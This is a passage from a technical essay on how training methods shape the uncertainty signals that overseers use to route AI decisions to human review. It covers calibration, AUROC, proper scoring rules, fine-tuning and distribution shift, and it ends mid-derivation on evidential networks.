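# Does the training algorithm decide which uncertainty signals a model can offer?

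## What is an uncertainty signal, and how is one tested?

An uncertainty signal is any number that an overseer can read from an AI system and that should rise when the system is likely to be wrong or has met an unfamiliar situation. It helps the overseer decide when the system may act alone and when it should stop, ask for help or hand the case to a person. Some methods for judging these signals are older than modern AI and come from grading weather forecasts. Today's systems include image classifiers, game-playing agents, robots and chatbots, which learn by different training methods, and each method provides different numbers to read.

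*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) describes a typical example. A system predicts whether a case will end in the finding of a violation. If it is confident enough, its prediction stands. Otherwise the case goes to a human reviewer. Whoever oversees the system has to choose which number triggers the review and at what threshold. These choices determine how many cases the system decides alone, how accurate it is on them, what share of its would-be errors reaches the reviewer, and what share of wrong decisions goes uncaught. The obvious candidate for the number is the probability the model assigns to its prediction. Whether that probability is suitable depends partly on how the model learned to produce it.

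### Five kinds of training

Supervised learning fits a model to examples with known answers. The usual objective is the log loss, −log p(y | x), which gets smaller as the model gives the right answer y a higher probability for the input x. An image classifier trained this way outputs a probability for each class. In a language model's first stage of training, the right answer is the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on example answers, using the same loss.

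Reinforcement learning trains an agent using rewards instead of known answers. The agent acts in an environment, and training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the best policy as one that maximises the expected sum of rewards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) groups algorithms by what they learn while searching for this policy.

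Value-based methods learn to estimate how much reward will follow each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The best-known example is the deep Q-network. Its loss, as Lockwood and Si (2022), in *A Review of Uncertainty for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give it, is the square of

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

the gap between the estimate Q for action a in state s and a fresher target: the reward r that just arrived plus the best estimate for the next state s′, discounted by γ. What comes out is one action value per action, in units of reward. None of these numbers is a probability.

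Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy, which outputs a probability for each action. The system samples actions, and the update makes an action more probable if it received more reward than the alternatives and less probable if it received less. When the policy is a language model, the action is a piece of text. If a program can mark the answers, this is reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

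Model-based methods learn to predict the environment's next state from the current state and the action, then use the predictions to choose actions. Their distinctive output is the predicted next state, which the agent can soon compare with the real one.

Preference training starts from judgements about which of two answers is better. In its common form, a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and a policy-gradient method then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The language model outputs token probabilities under both methods, but the first also provides a reward model that scores each whole answer.

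### What "unsure" can mean

Uncertainty is aleatoric if it comes from randomness in the world, which more data would not remove, and epistemic if it comes from the learner's lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares asking whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails with asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would answer fifty-fifty to both, but could settle only the second with a dictionary. In Lockwood and Si's examples from games, chess has no aleatoric uncertainty and poker has a good deal.

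A popular way to put numbers on the split considers many candidate models θ that all fit the training data. With H for entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and I for mutual information, it reads

$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta \mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

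For the coin, every candidate model gives 50% to each side. The candidates' average entropy is one bit, the same as the entropy of their average prediction, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. For "kichwa", suppose half the candidates give 100% to "head" and half give 100% to "tail". Each candidate's prediction has zero entropy, but their average prediction has one bit, so all the uncertainty is epistemic.

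Researchers do not agree on what epistemic uncertainty means. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a learner with only two candidate models left, which completely disagree, much like the "kichwa" example. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement, but close to zero if it means the number of models still in play, because only two remain. The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also depends on how the problem is described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the data record one feature but separate cleanly once a second is added, so the uncertainty that looked irreducible was irreducible only with the first feature alone.

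*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that people use these two terms for too many different quantities. It shows that, on a finite dataset, the epistemic term above can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. The paper instead defines uncertainty as the expected loss from the best available action. This gives the variance when the loss is squared error, and the entropy when it is log loss. Two overseers with different loss functions may therefore need different measures of uncertainty, even for the same model. This definition seems the more useful starting point for designing a trigger, though the older terms still help describe where uncertainty comes from.

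Novelty is also a separate property, because it concerns the input and where it came from. Ideally, uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, and sometimes it does. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a model fitted to a sine curve between −π and π has an error band that widens outside that range. But the same notes show a classifier of handwritten digits that is uncertain about some digits and very sure about some pictures of clothing.

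Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* why a classifier's uncertainty about a label is a poor test of whether an image is novel. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns the features that separate cats from dogs. If an aeroplane shares some of the doglike features, the classifier may label it a dog with high confidence. Meanwhile, a familiar kind of photograph produces real doubt about the label when it contains several labelled objects. They tested uncertainty scores on such photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and on images of unseen classes. The scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing. Epistemic uncertainty, measured by disagreement between candidate models, does not solve the problem. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, the models would converge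 and stop disagreeing, but an aeroplane would still be novel. A trigger for likely error and a trigger for novelty therefore need separate tests.

### Calibration and discrimination

A signal is calibrated if its probabilities agree with frequencies: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin b by the number of predictions n_b in it:

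$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|.$$

Two other measures score each prediction by itself. Let p_i be the confidence in answer i, and let y_i be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{log\ loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bigl[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss, but they treat extreme errors very differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares several solar-flare forecasts. One, from the Korean Space Weather Agency, has an infinite log loss, which happens when a forecaster rules out something that then occurs. Its Brier score is unremarkable, and slightly better than that of another forecast with a finite log loss.

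Both are proper scoring rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a rule S as proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, where S(P, Q) is the expected penalty when the forecast is P and the outcome follows Q. The rule is strictly proper if only the true distribution reaches the minimum. For an event with a true probability of 70%, the expected penalty under the Brier score is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.9 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1. Counting wrong guesses is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast above one half has the same expected penalty of 0.30.

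Discrimination asks something else: does the signal put the errors above the correct answers? With u for the uncertainty signal,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(u_{\text{error}} > u_{\text{correct}}\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\bigl(u_{\text{error}} = u_{\text{correct}}\bigr).$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC in terms of a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often that bet wins. The formula is the same for novelty, with new inputs in place of wrong answers and familiar inputs in place of right ones.

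A signal can have one of the two properties without the other. Suppose seven of ten answers are right and three are wrong. Signal A gives 99% confidence to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one. Signal B gives 70% to all ten.

| Measure | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal-width bins | 0.278 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.271 | 0.210 |
| Log loss | 0.906 | 0.611 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 |

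B scores better on three of the four measures but is useless for choosing which answers to review. An overseer who takes A at face value and sends anything under 90% to a person would catch no errors, but a threshold of 97% would flag all three errors and nothing else.

Dimitriadis and colleagues split a mean score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty of the task itself. For the Brier score, this gives 0.271 − 0.210 + 0.210 for A and 0 − 0 + 0.210 for B. Anyone with a set of marked answers can make A perfect by mapping 99% to "right" and 95% to "wrong", but relabelling can't improve B because its discrimination is zero.

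Conversely, rescaling a signal without changing the order of the cases does not change its AUROC. For this reason, recalibration did not improve the choice of pixels for human review in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which studies systems that mark out regions in images. The repaired signal A has both good calibration and good deferral, so the paper goes too far when it also claims that the two contradict each other except in trivial cases.

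Real signals fall between A and B. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that published AUROC values for language models on factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. That share was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Under human oversight, reviewers would have to check the withheld answers.

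ECE depends on how predictions are binned. If 95% and 99% fall into separate bins, A's error becomes 0.292. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates that with many bins and little data, some bins hold a single prediction, and then the average means little. ECE also does not test epistemic uncertainty. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, points out that two inputs can have the same average prediction across several models while the models agree on one and disagree on the other, and ordinary calibration does not distinguish between them.

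AUROC has a different weakness, which is that scores for error detection may not be comparable across models, because each model makes its own mistakes. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) warns against such comparisons, though it accepts many AUROC comparisons for detecting novel inputs. Across 523 ImageNet classifiers, *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) found a correlation of just 0.03 between AUROC and accuracy, which is evidence against the worry that less accurate models score higher simply because they make more, and easier, mistakes. The safest comparison is still between two signals on the same model, but even that is imprecise with a small sample. In the review case at the start, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked 200 cases by the chance of a violation with an AUROC of 0.851, but the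 95% interval ran from 0.80 to 0.90, which easily includes the 0.831 of a simple model based on word frequencies.

Many current language models have little published calibration data to compare. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

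### Where a signal comes from

An overseer can look for a signal in three places. One is the system's output, which includes class, token and action probabilities, action values, predicted states and reward scores. A language model can also write a stated confidence, such as "I am 80% sure", into its answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that stated confidence and token probabilities are not interchangeable, since either can be well calibrated when the other is not. Stated confidence also changes with the wording of the prompt.

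An uncertainty signal can also come from the network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers from which it computes the output. They may hold information that the output leaves out, but reading it requires fitting a probe, which is a small classifier. The remaining option is to add parts to the system, such as a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, or an ensemble of several models whose disagreement serves as the signal.

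A built-in signal is one that the trained system already computes, such as an output probability. An added signal needs extra parts or extra training. A probe counts as an added signal, even though it reads activations the system already computes. The training objective shapes a built-in signal directly, whereas an engineer can often attach the same kind of added signal to systems trained quite differently. Reinforcement learning relies heavily on added signals. Lockwood and Si write that the standard deep algorithms have little or no measure of their own uncertainty, and all fourteen systems in their survey table add one.

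### What "training algorithm" bundles together

Talk of a training algorithm usually covers at least three things: the objective, the data the system learns from and the rule that turns a score into a change in the network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and several policy-gradient methods in roughly these terms, as combinations of a data source, a reward function and an algorithm that sets the size of each update. The losses look alike when written side by side:

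$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{examples}}\bigl[\log \pi(y \mid x)\bigr], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{policy gradient}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[A(x,y)\log \pi(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

Here π is the model, and A, the advantage, is the reward for answer y relative to other answers to the same question. The policy-gradient version learns from the model's own answers, unlike the supervised version, which learns from answers written by someone else. Because A is relative, the policy-gradient version can also make bad answers less likely, as well as making good ones more likely.

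*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) shows how misleading it can be to compare training algorithms that differ in two ways at once. The paper studies forgetting, the loss of old skills while a model learns a new task. Supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The two methods differ in whether the model learns from its own answers or outside ones, and in whether it learns from negative examples. Tests of all four combinations showed that learning from the model's own answers, rather than using negative examples, protected the old skills.

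In a small task with images of digits, where many different labellings counted as correct, the researchers also picked the labelling closest to what the model already did and trained on it with the ordinary supervised loss. That model forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning gave the same balance of new skill and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself, so most of the effect came from the data rather than the algorithm.

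The result concerns forgetting and may not carry over to uncertainty. But anyone who blames the policy gradient for a chatbot's overconfidence after reinforcement learning risks making the same mistake. The reward may have favoured confident guessing, the training questions may have been too narrow, or the updates may have moved the model far from where it began. An experiment that changes one of these factors and holds the others fixed is more informative here than a comparison of two finished models.

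## Why does supervised training tend to give calibrated probabilities, and when does it fail?

Supervised training usually minimises log loss, which is strictly proper: on average, a model does best by reporting the true probability. Take a group of inputs whose label is "yes" 60% of the time, and let q be the probability the model gives to "yes". Its expected loss on this group is

$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q).$$

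The slope of this curve, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.6, where the loss is 0.673. The loss is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.984 at 0.9 and 1.848 at 0.99, and it grows without limit as q approaches 1.

The best q is 0.6 whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic.

### From one label to a trained network

This calculation assumes that q can change for one group of inputs without affecting the others. In a network, all inputs share the same weights, so improving q for one group can worsen it for another, and training usually ends some way above the lowest possible loss. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, show that a proper loss alone does not guarantee calibration. Their example is logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the input features through a fixed S-shaped curve. Half the cases have label 0, with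 x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half have label 1, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of label 1 is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. An S-curve cannot follow these steps, and the fitted model is badly miscalibrated. The same model would have been perfectly calibrated if it had predicted 0.5 every time, but its log loss would have been higher.

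What guarantees calibration is a condition on easy corrections. Suppose a model reports 90% on a group of cases of which only 60% are positive. Anyone could replace each 90% with 60%, without looking at the inputs again, and cut the loss on those cases from 0.984 to 0.673. Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor f is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction κ of this kind helps:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y, f(x))\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y, \kappa(f(x)))\bigr] \quad \text{for every } \kappa:[0,1]\to[0,1],$$

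where ℓ is any strictly proper loss. This condition is local loss optimality. The proof is short. If f is calibrated, the cases where it outputs v are positive with probability v, and a proper loss is lowest at v. If f is not calibrated, replacing each v with the actual frequency lowers the loss.

Real networks are at best nearly calibrated, so the paper also proves an approximate version. Let the gap be the most that any smooth correction can save in squared loss, and let smCE be the smooth calibration error, a relative of ECE that needs no bins. Then

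$$\mathrm{smCE}^2 \le \mathrm{gap} \le 2\,\mathrm{smCE}.$$

For example, if no smooth correction can reduce the loss by more than 0.01, smCE is at most 0.1. A similar pair of bounds holds for log loss.

The argument that actual training leaves no easy correction is mostly heuristic. A deep network can represent a smooth correction with a few extra layers, so training, or an engineer who adds layers and retrains, should already have found any correction that would noticeably reduce the loss. This argument doesn't apply to logistic regression, which has no layers to add. Błasiok and colleagues prove calibration for idealised training that minimises the loss plus a penalty for complexity, as long as corrections add little complexity. They call the corresponding claim about ordinary gradient descent informal and speculative.

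Local loss optimality is also a weak condition. A model can satisfy it by giving every input the overall base rate, even though it then discriminates no better than signal B did.

### When training loss and test loss part ways

The theorem is about the expected loss on new cases, but training lowers the loss on particular examples. The best-known failure of calibration comes from this difference. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a 5-layer network with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its confidence was far above its accuracy.

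Guo and colleagues also tracked a 110-layer network during training. Late in the run, its log loss on test images rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident, and the extra confidence carries over to test images that it gets wrong. Deeper networks and wider networks were less well calibrated, as were networks trained with weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but they did not claim that these factors caused the miscalibration.

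Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. The engineer picks the T that minimises log loss on held-out examples, and the predicted class never changes. Adjusting this one number often removed most of the calibration error, so training had failed to make a very easy correction.

Newer image models are often underconfident instead. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that ConvNeXt, with 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet, had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.016. It also reduced the ECE of an older Vision Transformer from 0.038 to 0.021.

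Błasiok and colleagues suggest that models trained on huge datasets avoid the old overconfidence because their training loss and test loss are almost the same. That does not explain underconfidence, which is just as easy to correct. Regularisation seems a likely cause. One common form, label smoothing, trains the network on softened labels. With 1,000 classes and a smoothing rate of 0.1, the target for the correct class is 0.9001 instead of 1. Minimising the log loss calibrates the network to these softened labels, so a network that fits its targets will report about 90% on images it always gets right.

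### From tokens to answers

Training a base language model minimizes its log loss on tokens, but an overseer usually wants to know how far to trust an answer. The same answer can begin with different tokens, as in "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether calibration on tokens carries over to meanings.

For each question, they sampled 50 answers and grouped them by meaning. In mathematics, a program extracted and compared the final results. For most other answers, a second language model shortened each one and judged which were equivalent. The confidence is the share of samples in the largest group, and the prediction counts as right if that group matches the reference answer. If 35 of the 50 samples mean Paris, the model's answer is Paris with 70% confidence.

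In symbols, let p(z | x) be the probability that the model answers question x with text z, and let B(x, z) be the group to which that text belongs. The probability of group k is

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x).$$

Write k\* for the most probable group and c for its probability. The model is calibrated if the reference answer y falls in k\* with frequency c among the questions with confidence c. A correction is now a rule τ that looks only at c and makes all the texts in the top group more or less probable together:

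$$p_\tau(z \mid x) \propto p(z \mid x)\, \exp\bigl(\tau(c)\,\mathbf{1}[B(x,z)=k^*]\bigr), \qquad -1 \le \tau(c) \le 1.$$

The equivalence theorem states that

$$\Pr\bigl(B(x,y)=k^* \mid c\bigr) = c \;\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\; \mathbb{E}[-\log p(y \mid x)] \le \mathbb{E}[-\log p_\tau(y \mid x)] \;\text{ for every } \tau.$$

A language model is calibrated on meanings exactly when no rule that raises or lowers the probability of its most likely answer, based only on its confidence in that answer, would reduce its ordinary log loss. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Setting the adjustment τ(0.7) to about −0.44 reduces its confidence on these questions to 60% and lowers log loss by an average of 0.023 per question. The theorem holds for any way of grouping answers, not just grouping by meaning.

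The theorem is one link in a longer argument, and the support for the other links is weaker:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| If a model can predict its own spread of answers, the correction is easy to learn | Proof that the correction is easy to represent, which is a weaker claim |
| If a correction is easy to learn, pretraining has already made it | Assumption, with a proof of a related result for idealised training |
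| If no correction of this kind is left, the model is calibrated | Full proof |

The condition in the top row arises because a language model writes one token at a time. To lower the probability of the Paris group from 70% to 60%, the model has to adjust the probability of the first token, before it has written an answer. It therefore needs an early estimate of which group its answer will fall into, but making that estimate doesn't require identifying the correct answer.

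Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of extra ones. They trained the extra weights to predict, from the question alone, how the model's sampled answers would be distributed over the groups. Across five sizes of the Qwen2.5 base model and three answer styles, calibration error was low in the cases where this prediction was easy to learn. The prediction was hardest to learn when the model reasoned at length, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. This check needs no marked answers, so an engineer could run it on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, but the published test covers only one dataset of school mathematics problems.

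### What 650 evaluations found

The main experiment consisted of more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It used two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or after writing out their reasoning (chain-of-thought).

Base models that answered without chain-of-thought were nearly all well calibrated, in both short and full-sentence answers. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Other measures of calibration do improve with size. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested Pythia base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Expected calibration error fell steadily as the models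 grew, although all of them scored barely above chance. This does not conflict with the first result, because Zhu, Xu and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of an answer letter.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The first two were better calibrated than the third, which was markedly miscalibrated. Their theory covers the first two, which use log loss. It gives no reason to expect calibration from DPO, though it does not rule it out. The comparison covers only one family of models. It also cannot show how much of the miscalibration came from the DPO objective, because the DPO stage changes the training data too.

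Chain-of-thought made even the base models poorly calibrated on the mathematics problems, although they were well calibrated when they had to answer immediately. The argument accounts for this, because a model that needs its reasoning to reach the answer cannot predict the answer before reasoning. The base models became underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the right answer and the rest scatter over different wrong ones, the confidence is 60%, but across many such problems the most common answer is almost always right. Post-trained models with chain-of-thought were underconfident on the easier problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

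Underconfidence is the safer kind of miscalibration for an overseer, but it creates extra review work. A rule that sends every answer with confidence under 80% to a person would send many correct solutions. The signal also requires generating 50 answers for every question.

### Unfamiliar inputs

All of this applies to the distribution on which training minimised the loss. In the standard early demonstration of what happens elsewhere, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) distorted ImageNet and CIFAR-10 photographs in 16 ways at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, gave a low ECE on mild distortions and a much higher one on severe ones. Ensembles of ten networks held up better, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters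 did not hold up better, so size alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage. The team also showed letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, and most methods classified the letters with high confidence.

Hekler and colleagues later found, however, that the calibration error of recent image models went down under shift. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of test photographs, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for recent models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for older ones. The recent models started out underconfident, and shift pushes confidence up relative to accuracy, so the two errors partly cancel. These models do not seem to be better at recognising unfamiliar images. Temperature scaling removes the initial underconfidence, so the errors no longer cancel. At the strongest distortion, it raised one recent model's ECE by 0.034.

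In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied calibration under realistic changes in the data, such as a new hospital scanner or a new location, across eight tasks and 420 models. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Ensembling remained among the best ways to improve calibration under shift. For single models, adding a few unrelated images to the data used for recalibration helped most. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data.

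Broad pretraining does not remove the problem, though. In tests of foundation models for satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that one model had an ECE of 0.400 under heavy cloud, and still had 0.403 after temperature scaling fitted on clear images. A correction fitted to familiar cases cannot account for how far confidence will drift on unfamiliar ones.

### Does supervised fine-tuning damage calibration?

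Several studies found that supervised fine-tuning harms calibration, even though it also uses log loss and so should be harmless by the argument so far. It did almost no harm in the Mistral comparison.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-7B on instructions with example answers, and measured its calibration on ordinary text, facts and MMLU. Fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, and more passes over the data did more damage. Training on Alpaca, a set of fairly uniform machine-written answers, did more harm than training on an equally large sample of answers written by volunteers. After one pass over the volunteers' answers, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but further passes reversed the gain. Using LoRA instead of updating all the weights prevented most of the damage. Applying reinforcement learning from preferences to the Alpaca model afterwards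 did no significant further harm, but that stage also used LoRA, so this result is weak evidence that preference training is harmless in general.

A comparison of finished models shows how large the total effect of post-training can be. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on MMLU before and after it, with and without the chat format that marks whose turn it is. Their ECE covers all four answer options:

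| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131 on average. The chat format added another 0.027 to ECE. Models also gave identical answers more confidence when the answers appeared in their own turn rather than the user's. The average gap was 16 to 27 points, depending on how the models were asked for their confidence. Moving an answer into the user's turn before asking is therefore a simple way to reduce overconfidence.

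These models had other post-training besides supervised fine-tuning, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning. *BaseCal* (2026) lists four published explanations for overconfidence after post-training: overlap between the fine-tuning and pretraining data, forgetting, biased rewards, and preference training that suppresses alternative answers. Only the first two could apply to supervised fine-tuning alone.

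Perhaps the simplest explanation that reconciles the studies is that log loss calibrates a model only to the data it trains on. Pretraining covers an enormous range of text, while fine-tuning optimises the model for a much narrower set. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, explain the loss of calibration after fine-tuning this way, treating MMLU as outside the fine-tuning distribution. They found that label smoothing reduced calibration error on MMLU after fine-tuning, with almost no loss of accuracy, but it helped less in the 3-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.

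The results of Zhu and colleagues fit this explanation well. Uniform data should harm calibration more than varied data, and LoRA should limit the harm because it changes the model less. The effect of repeated passes is harder to interpret, because they move the model further towards narrow data but can also cause the overfitting seen in the image classifiers of 2017, which were overconfident even on test images of the kind they had trained on. Measuring calibration after each pass, both on unseen examples of the fine-tuning kind and on outside benchmarks, would separate the two causes, because overfitting should worsen calibration on both, while narrow data should worsen it only on the outside benchmarks.

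The explanation should therefore say that log loss calibrates a model to new data of the kind it trained on, as long as training stops before the test loss rises. Nakkiran and colleagues believe that developers of language models usually stop in time, whereas developers of image classifiers track the error rate and keep training past that point. The explanation is also consistent with the good calibration of their fine-tuned Mistral model, because fine-tuning doesn't necessarily change a pretrained model much.

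A model's training data can also differ from the truth. Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. If most of the text on a subject repeats a myth, a model lowers its log loss by giving the myth a high probability. An overseer who reads that probability as the chance of being right will be misled on subjects where people are often wrong.

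Fine-tuning a model on the same task it is tested on can still worsen how well its confidence scores rank its answers. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers translation, reading comprehension and mathematics, with six models and twelve confidence scores. It uses "calibration" to mean the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well a score ranks bad outputs below good ones and is therefore closer to discrimination. Fine-tuning made this ratio worse in 112 of 216 combinations and better in 104, and 43 of the declines and 47 of the gains were statistically significant. This is consistent with the theory, which covers the calibration that a proper loss produces but not whether fine-tuning improves a particular score's ranking of answers. Some scores also rose when an output resembled the fine-tuning data, regardless of its quality. In one set of runs, the ratio fell by as much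 as 0.290 between consecutive passes over the data, enough to turn a useful review trigger into a poor one, so a threshold chosen before fine-tuning needs to be tested again afterwards.

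## Can one model be trained to report its own ignorance?

A calibrated prediction of 50% can come from knowledge or from ignorance. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that predicts coin tosses. The model may give heads 50% because it recognises a fair coin, or because it cannot distinguish coins that favour heads from coins that favour tails by the same amount, and so averages over them. Half the tosses land on heads in both situations, so the model is calibrated in both. Having a human reviewer inspect the coin helps only if it is biased, and an overseer cannot tell from the 50% whether it is.

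### Probabilities of probabilities

One response is to use a second-order predictor, which outputs a distribution Q over possible values of the true probability instead of a single probability. Q should have a sharp peak at 0.5 for a coin known to be fair and be spread out for a coin of unknown bias. The mean of Q is the ordinary prediction, and the spread of Q is the uncertainty signal.

Evidential networks are the main example of a single model trained to report its own ignorance. For each class k, the network outputs a positive number α_k. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over the possible class probabilities. The predicted probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum of all the α's, and a larger sum makes the distribution narrower. With two classes, the outputs (1, 1) and (100, 100) both predict 50%, but the first spreads the distribution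 evenly between 0 and 1, while the second keeps nearly all of it within about seven points of 50%. If this worked, training a single network would be enough to get a measure of ignorance from one forward pass.

The difficulty lies in the loss. Training data hold an outcome y for each input, but never the true probability. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, analyse the losses that evidential networks and similar methods use. Their general form is

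$$L(Q,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\bigl[\ell(\theta,y)\bigr] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_0),$$

where ℓ is an ordinary loss such as squared error, Q₀ is the uniform distribution, KL measures how far Q departs from it, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

Suppose first that λ is zero. With squared error, and μ for the mean of Q, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\bigl[(\theta-y)^2\bigr] = (\mu-y)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_Q(\theta).$$

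Spread adds to the loss whatever the outcome, so training drives the spread to zero, whether the model has seen ten tosses or a million. Bengs and colleagues prove this for any convex ℓ, including log loss.

The penalty is there to prevent this collapse, but it creates another problem. Let f be the share of heads in the data. With squared error, and if Q can take any shape, the best Q is a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1:

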